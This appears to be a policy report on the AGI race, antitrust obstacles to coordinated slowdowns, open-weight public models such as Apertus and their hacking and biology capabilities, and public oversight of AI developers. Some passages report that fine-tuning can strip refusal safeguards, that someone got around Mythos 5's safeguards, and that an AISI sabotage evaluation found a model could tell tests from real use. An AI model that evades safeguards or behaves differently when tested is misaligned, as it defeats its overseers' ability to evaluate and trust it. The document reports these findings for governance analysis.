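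*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, if total resources are fixed, having more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway.

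The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between labs with their own compute. A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk by at least:

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, each lab demands a reduction of 8.25%. If a rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would lose its place, so a reduction of only 0.25% would be enough.

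| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Months to far-superhuman AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, head start worth half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10%. Comparing the rows is more useful than reading the absolute values. Going from three labs to two helps slightly less than halving the value of a head start does, and a common rule helps far more than either.

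### Has competition shortened testing?

Nobody seems to have properly measured how industry structure affects the race between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues in general terms that delaying a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The more specific evidence comes from journalists and former employees, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

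The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may have been a coincidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. The newspaper linked this to pressure from competitors, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

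OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also makes the link between competition and caution explicit. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that it won't add much to the overall risk.

There is also evidence of restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it initially gave only trusted testers access to the strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a strong reason to look fast-growing.

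Laboratory games give weak support to the idea that competitive pressure leads developers to take more risks. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a safe step moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5, but unsafe steps raise the risk of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that always playing unsafe is the better strategy until the maximum risk reaches about 52% against a rival who always plays safe, or 92% against one who always plays unsafe. In its experiment, players took more risks when they fell behind. The support is weak because the players had little at stake and, unlike developers, had no lawyers and no reputation to protect.

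A regulator could get much better evidence by requiring developers to report how many days they test each finished model. If a developer's average fell from 40 days when it was ahead to 25 after a rival overtook it, and automation couldn't explain the drop, competition would probably be the cause.

### What separation and equal access would do

Splitting Gemini from Google's cloud would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, so the main result of the race models doesn't directly apply. But without Google's other profits, an independent Gemini would have to raise money from investors or earn it from customers, which would almost certainly slow it at first. It is much less clear whether the split would make Gemini more careful. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, taking money from a company in a market with few competitors delays AGI but makes it more dangerous when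 it arrives. Investors might also press an independent company to release models sooner.

Equal access to chips and cloud would probably intensify the race, because it could add developers and bring existing ones closer together. In the original model, if everyone's capabilities are public and *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If equal access cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.1, even with no new teams. The direction of this effect is fairly certain, but its size isn't, because a company that gets fair terms still has to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training run, and equal access doesn't create more chips during a shortage.

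More developers are also harder to police. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team that gets caught earns nothing. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, one unsafe team among three gets 43% of the market instead of 33%. A 22% chance of being caught would cancel that gain. With ten teams, the chance would have to be 30%.

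Interoperability rules could have the opposite effect, because a head start is worth less if customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of about 5.8% for four labs when a head start is worth half as much, compared with 8.25% for three labs when it keeps its full value. The four labs would therefore be more willing to slow down. Nobody has measured by how much easier switching would reduce the value of a head start, so this effect is plausible but unproven.

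Separation would also remove one reason to hurry. Google may want to put a new model into Search quickly to keep users from leaving, and an independent Gemini would have no search engine to defend. But an independent Gemini would also have less to lose from a disaster. Alphabet risks its entire business if Gemini causes one, whereas a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion. Separation could therefore either slow the race or speed it up.

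The ban on cross-equity stakes in Representative Jayapal's framework is harder to reconcile with safety. Antitrust lawyers dislike such stakes because they make companies compete less hard, but weaker competition can also make the race safer. Suppose two developers each own 20% of the other. The winner's shareholders keep 80% of the prize and the loser's get 20%, which lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75. In the two-team example that began with a 50% chance of disaster, the chance falls to 33%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study promises to share very large profits.

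Separating cloud from models looks unlikely to change the race much in either direction. Equal access is the bigger risk, but adding interoperability rules would probably reduce that risk.

### When rivals may agree to slow down

A developer could also slow down on its own, but this achieves little. If one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. The economists quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution.

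In Gan's model, how rivals react when one lab slows down slightly depends partly on the number of labs. With two labs, the other also slows down. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that.

Developers who want to avoid this problem have to act together, and competition law may forbid that. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

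The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. One proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, would have developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and have others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

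A safety justification might not help. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each for a year, the damages would be $600 million, tripled to $1.8 billion.

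European law has similar limits. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, assess 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers and conclude that several could breach Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 does allow an agreement that improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A shared safety test could plausibly qualify. A pause would have more trouble qualifying, because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, and most of the people it protects aren't customers.

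Companies can cooperate with much less risk in other ways that don't take products away from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they joined more than 100 companies in a public letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

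### Exemptions and the slowdown debate of 2026

The legal question became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Nine days after the essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development. The suit shows how quickly litigation can follow, though public support for the same idea doesn't prove an agreement.

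AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse" and favours structured safety talks instead. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

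| Route | What it protects | Would it cover a pause? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and standards work: rule of reason, and single damages if the companies notify officials | Probably not, since it excludes most limits on members' other research | In force |
| New federal guidelines on collaboration | Conduct the agencies describe, though private plaintiffs could still sue | Perhaps | Agencies opened an inquiry in 2026 |
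| Banks–Schiff bill | Sharing threat information | No | No sign of enactment |
| Broad exemption | A coordinated slowdown | Yes | Administration hostile |
| Law requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds | Compliance with the law | Yes | No sign of enactment |

The last route seems best. Felstead points out that obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy, and a law would also bind a developer that didn't want to join. It would let officials rather than competitors decide when to stop, which answers much of the antimonopoly objection. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI took a similar position in June, saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

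Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that this may raise antitrust concerns.

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more closely in December, after their models found weaknesses in cryptography. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause that research. Their December 5 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not announce a pause. It said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

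The two rivals evidently felt able to coordinate publicly about a specific danger without a new exemption, which is useful evidence against the claim that antitrust law prevents all safety cooperation. Their example is much less informative about a general slowdown, since they kept selling their models and could each have adopted the restrictions alone. If they had agreed to stop selling, an official request wouldn't automatically have protected them, because American courts don't treat informal government approval as an exemption from the Sherman Act. The statement also didn't bind Google or anyone else whose models might find the same weaknesses.

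## Openly released public models and dangerous capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict access to their cryptography findings because their models run on computers they control. Many advocates of public AI want governments to give up this control over the models they fund by publishing the weights, and preferably the training data and code.

One reason to release a public model's weights openly is that taxpayers have already paid for the model. The Free Software Foundation Europe has made this argument about ordinary software since 2017, under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" Open weights also let a hospital use the model while keeping patient records on its own servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions two more benefits. No provider can change or retire a copy that someone depends on, and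 researchers can do safety work that requires the weights.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, wants communities to manage AI models, data and compute as a commons. He relies on Elinor Ostrom's research into how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation. Ostrom distinguished a commons, which has members and rules, from open access, where anyone can take anything. Publishing a model's weights creates something much closer to open access, because nobody decides who may use them or penalises abuse. Universities that shared weights only among themselves, under agreed rules, would be closer to Ostrom's commons.

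### Openness and market power

Some advocates also expect open models to weaken the largest AI companies. Narechania and Sitaraman disagree, both because open models still need chips and clouds and because big companies are good at profiting from open projects. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a cloud database service based on the open-source MongoDB, and competed with MongoDB's developers. Google, Apple and Microsoft absorbed Firefox's best features into their own browsers, which now have far more users. Meta gave away PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, and can now easily adopt research that others do with it. Some licences even forbid using an open product to challenge its owner.

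Narechania and Sitaraman also cite Linux, which never displaced Windows on personal computers. This is a weaker example, because Linux runs most of the world's servers, including those in the big clouds. But its success didn't make the cloud business less concentrated.

Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Amazon charges customers rent to run Ergo on its servers, and would charge them the same rent to run a public model. Nvidia, which is buying the main website for downloading open models, would sell the chips. A good public model could therefore put pressure on OpenAI's prices but would do little to lower Amazon's server prices or Nvidia's chip prices.

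### The public models so far

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the most open of the national models. The Swiss AI Initiative, which brings together two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, publishes the model's weights, training data, code and methods. Version 1.5, from 2026, added reasoning and non-text input.

| Model | Public role | Parameters | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
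| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | Public institutions built it on a public supercomputer | 8bn and 70bn | Weights, data, code and methods |
| BLOOM (international, 2022) | France granted time on a public supercomputer | 176bn | Weights and code; the licence bans some uses |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi, 2023) | A government research institute built it | 180bn | Weights and some data; the licence restricts hosting it for others |
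| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | A public supercomputing centre built it | 40bn | Weights, with few restrictions |
| Sarvam 105B (India, 2026) | A start-up built it with subsidised compute | 105bn | Weights |

Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence from the big clouds. Abu Dhabi's institute, for example, trained Falcon on Amazon's.

None of these models is near the frontier of late 2026. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, nearly 16 times as many as the larger Apertus. People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

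Apertus is also small by the measure that regulators use. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Future public models could easily exceed that threshold. One of Europe's planned gigafactories could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of the chips such a run needs.

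### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a weak safeguard or switch the model off. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. If the Apertus team found a serious danger and persuaded people to delete 99% of four million copies, 40,000 would remain. The number of copies is certainly lower, since some people download a model more than once, but anyone who still had one could share it again.

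People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can often reverse this. Some models have few safeguards in the first place. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for good or harm. The model refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

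Losing the ability to monitor a model is inconvenient for its developers even when nobody misuses it. The Apertus researchers can't see how people use downloaded copies, so in September 2026 they arranged to receive feedback volunteered by users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). The loss of monitoring also weakens regulation. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models. For instance, a duty to report serious incidents achieves little if the developer never hears about them.

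Governments can still use compute to limit what people do with a very large model, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. People can run these smaller models on a gaming computer at home, where cloud companies can't screen their use.

### How far behind open models are

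The lag between closed and open models determines how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

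The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a shorter lag for the previous version.

| Ability | Who measured it | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
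|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Overall | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 6 months |
| Overall | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

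AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed.

The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to do well on the public benchmarks.

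All these figures count from a closed model's release, which can come months after its developer finished it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies' long testing periods make Chinese developers look closer than they are. But a larger American lead doesn't help a bank's security team if it can't use a model because Anthropic hasn't released it. If a closed model is ready in January, defenders get it in April and an open equivalent appears in August, the technical lag is seven months but defenders have only four to prepare. Giving trusted defenders access in February would add two months.

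### Less than five months to fix 10,000 flaws

The best example of what a lag means for defenders is the period between April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and build sophisticated attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They concluded that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities.

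Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open Chinese models look dangerous, but other evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In that interval, GLM-5.3 found ways to attack six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

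Defenders therefore had less than five months' head start. To repair 10,000 flaws in 150 days, software companies would have had to fix about 67 a day, and their customers would still have had to install the updates. The head start was useful, but a head start of any length helps much more when companies can deliver a fix in two days instead of two weeks.

### Copying a model through its answers

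Closed weights don't fully protect a model's abilities, because another developer can copy some of them by distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first model's answers to a great many questions. A public developer that hosted its model could slow distillation by limiting each customer's use and looking for suspicious accounts.

American and Chinese companies disagree about how much of the short lag distillation explains. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) describes a run of accusations from American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but replies that Moonshot improved Kimi even after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to new designs. This is decent evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without distillation. Distillation may still have helped them, since they could have collected plenty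 of answers from American models before the defences improved.

Distillation could also be useful to public developers, which have little compute. In June 2026, the Apertus team released 16 small models to demonstrate distillation and another way of shrinking a model. A public developer could lawfully distil an open model whose licence allows it, and GLM-5.3 has a very permissive licence. The developer would then have to check whether its own model had also acquired dangerous capabilities.

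### Tests of dangerous help

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments, is the most careful public test of an open model's hacking ability. The two governments tested K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on attacks using 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | |
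| Flaws that gave the model full control of its target | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result should worry a small firm with poor security more than a bank. The result was also soon out of date, because weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it trailed only two American models on the same browser test, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

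The evidence on biology is thinner and mostly concerns closed models. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants attempted harmless tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

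Models seem to help novices much more with written questions than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them, but answering a question correctly evidently doesn't mean someone can do the experiment. The best open models of late 2026 are stronger overall than the closed models used in the laboratory trial, so its reassuring result may no longer hold. No comparable laboratory trial seems to have tested an open-weight model.

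### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since users can undo refusal training, some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

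The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool.

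Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks like the most promising safeguard for a public developer that trains its own model. The Apertus team already removes personal information from its data and respects requests to leave material out, so another filter would fit into its existing work. The method may not work as well at ten times the size, since a larger model may infer more from what remains. A well-funded group could also retrain the model more than the researchers did. Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training restored some of the missing abilities of Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans.

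Filtering training data is much less suitable for preventing hacking, because the skills needed to find a flaw are largely those of a good programmer. A model that had never seen insecure code would also be bad at repairing it.

Apertus' developers publish their training data, but a list of everything a filter had removed would show anyone planning an attack what to read. A public developer could publish the data it kept, describe the filter in general terms, and let a few outside experts inspect what it withheld.

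### What one more release adds

Many defenders of open models say a release should be judged by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added danger marginal risk.

Suppose 100 groups would use an open model to attack a hospital, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding in a year with the best model they can already download. On average, two attacks succeed each year. Releasing a public model that is no better leaves that average unchanged. A better public model that raises each group's chance to 3% adds one successful attack a year. If a private developer would otherwise have published an equally good model four months later, the public release adds only a third of an attack in total.

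OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. Even then it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. Testing the most dangerous version is sensible because somebody else could make it after the release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a public developer should have outsiders do the testing.

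The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that people can easily assume an equivalent model exists, or soon will. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. But the best open model was then about four months behind on hacking, and defenders still had until August, when GLM-5.3 arrived.

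Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the risk by 10%, each can call its own contribution minor, but the total risk is 2.6 times what it was. A public developer therefore needs a fixed upper limit on risk as well as a comparison with existing models.

The benefits of a release are marginal too. A Swiss hospital can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than Apertus. Apertus adds open training data, better coverage of small languages and a developer that answers to Swiss institutions, none of which requires a frontier model.

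### Ways to release a public model

A public developer has more choices than publishing the weights immediately or never.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Weights at once | Publish a better version | Apertus |
| Delayed release | Limited or hosted access, then weights | Repair the model, or cancel the release, before the date | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
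| Hosted access | Answers only | Monitor, ban, repair and withdraw | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Release below a capability threshold | Weights if the model passes tests, otherwise hosted access at most | Keep control of the most dangerous models | OpenAI's gpt-oss |

Developers' delays in publishing model weights have so far been short. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If security partners found 1,000 flaws and software companies fixed 20 a day, 720 would remain after two weeks, and fixing all 1,000 would take 50 days. Tying the release to the repairs would make more sense than tying it to a date.

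Hosted access gives a public developer the most control, but somebody has to pay for the computers, whereas people who download a model pay to run it themselves. Two hundred H100s at $3 an hour each cost about $5.3 million a year. A hosted service would also give the state records of what people ask, which many users wouldn't want.

Sharing weights within a group of universities, as a commons of the kind Ostrom studied, would let researchers study a model too dangerous to publish. The group would have to be small. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten members and 87% with 200. Letting researchers work with the weights inside one secure facility would be safer.

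For most public developers, it seems best to openly release only models that fall below a capability threshold. The developer would filter material on biological threats out of the training data, then offer the model through a hosted service while outside experts tested its most dangerous version. The developer could use training compute to choose which models need the full tests, but should base the release decision on the test results.

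The limits should be stricter for biology than for hacking. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and repair flaws, and a software update can reach millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. So a developer could reasonably publish a model that was no better at hacking than those already available, but should withhold one that gave substantial practical help with a biological weapon, even if a private company had already published something similar.

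Apertus would probably pass easily. It is weaker than many models that anyone can download, so keeping it behind a login would cost money without making people much safer. A model that used a whole gigafactory for several months might not pass. Its developer should settle the release rules before training starts, when nobody has an expensive model to defend.

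## Public control, independent oversight and state power

A government that writes rules for releasing its own model can ignore them, so someone outside the project has to be able to check whether it follows them. Advocates of public AI usually worry about the opposite problem, that a company will build a dangerous model and the state won't be able to test it properly. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that companies invest far too little in safety research, which is a public good. They want the government to have enough compute for its own staff and independent researchers to build and test frontier models.

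### Testers who don't depend on the developer

A professor who uses a university's own chips can publish an embarrassing result about Claude without worrying that Anthropic will stop paying for the research. The American research pilot offers weaker protection, because Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies supply some of the resources it gives researchers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-equipped public tester. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. AISI describes its computer access by the price of the machines rather than the hours it can use, so readers can't easily tell how much capacity safety research gets.

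The government announced the first £300 million for the AI Research Resource's supercomputers on the opening day of its AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The machines have since been opened to other uses. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for short projects, gave priority to fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. It did not list safety as a priority, though a safety project might have qualified as fundamental research. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol, is now also used by start-ups backed by a £500 million government fund for British companies. Each can get up to a million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

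If Isambard's 5,448 chips each run for 7,000 hours a year, they provide about 38 million chip-hours, so 38 start-ups with the maximum award would use all of it. A tenth reserved for safety research would be 3.8 million chip-hours. At the training speed Heim and colleagues assume, that could train about 140 models with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, enough for many experiments like the ones on filtering training data. But one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy the whole machine for more than three years.

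Public researchers can therefore do original work on small models, but they can study a frontier model closely only if its developer cooperates or has published the weights. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI put four models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. It reported initial evidence against such tendencies in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, and more chips wouldn't have changed that. (The result is also weaker than it sounds, because Opus 4.5 could tell the sabotage tests from ordinary use when AISI asked it to.)

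No British law requires developers to give AISI access to their models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a company refuses access before a release. The European Commission also had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which launched in April 2026, and confirmed only on June 1 that it had agreed terms, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A legal right to test models would help these evaluators more than another supercomputer would.

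AISI is less independent of ministers than of companies. It is part of the government's technology department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Its remit changed twice in 15 months, moving from AI safety in general towards national security. Ministers could change it again, or cut its budget after an inconvenient finding.

### What the American government did in 2026

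The United States shows how much control a government can have over AI without owning the developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary scheme for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom developers and officials select together. The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court.

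Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can keep a model to themselves. Officials and the leading companies could therefore control access together, which would strengthen those companies against smaller competitors. Antimonopoly scholars would recognise this as regulatory capture, although the government would also gain power.

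Ten days later, before this scheme was running, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, although, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, the order didn't require a general shutdown. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

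The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, which had found a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Amazon competes with Anthropic in models but also invests in it and rents it compute, so it had reasons both to report the flaw and to keep quiet. An official could reasonably want to act on such a warning within hours. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given it detailed written support for its position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the government or Anthropic was right.

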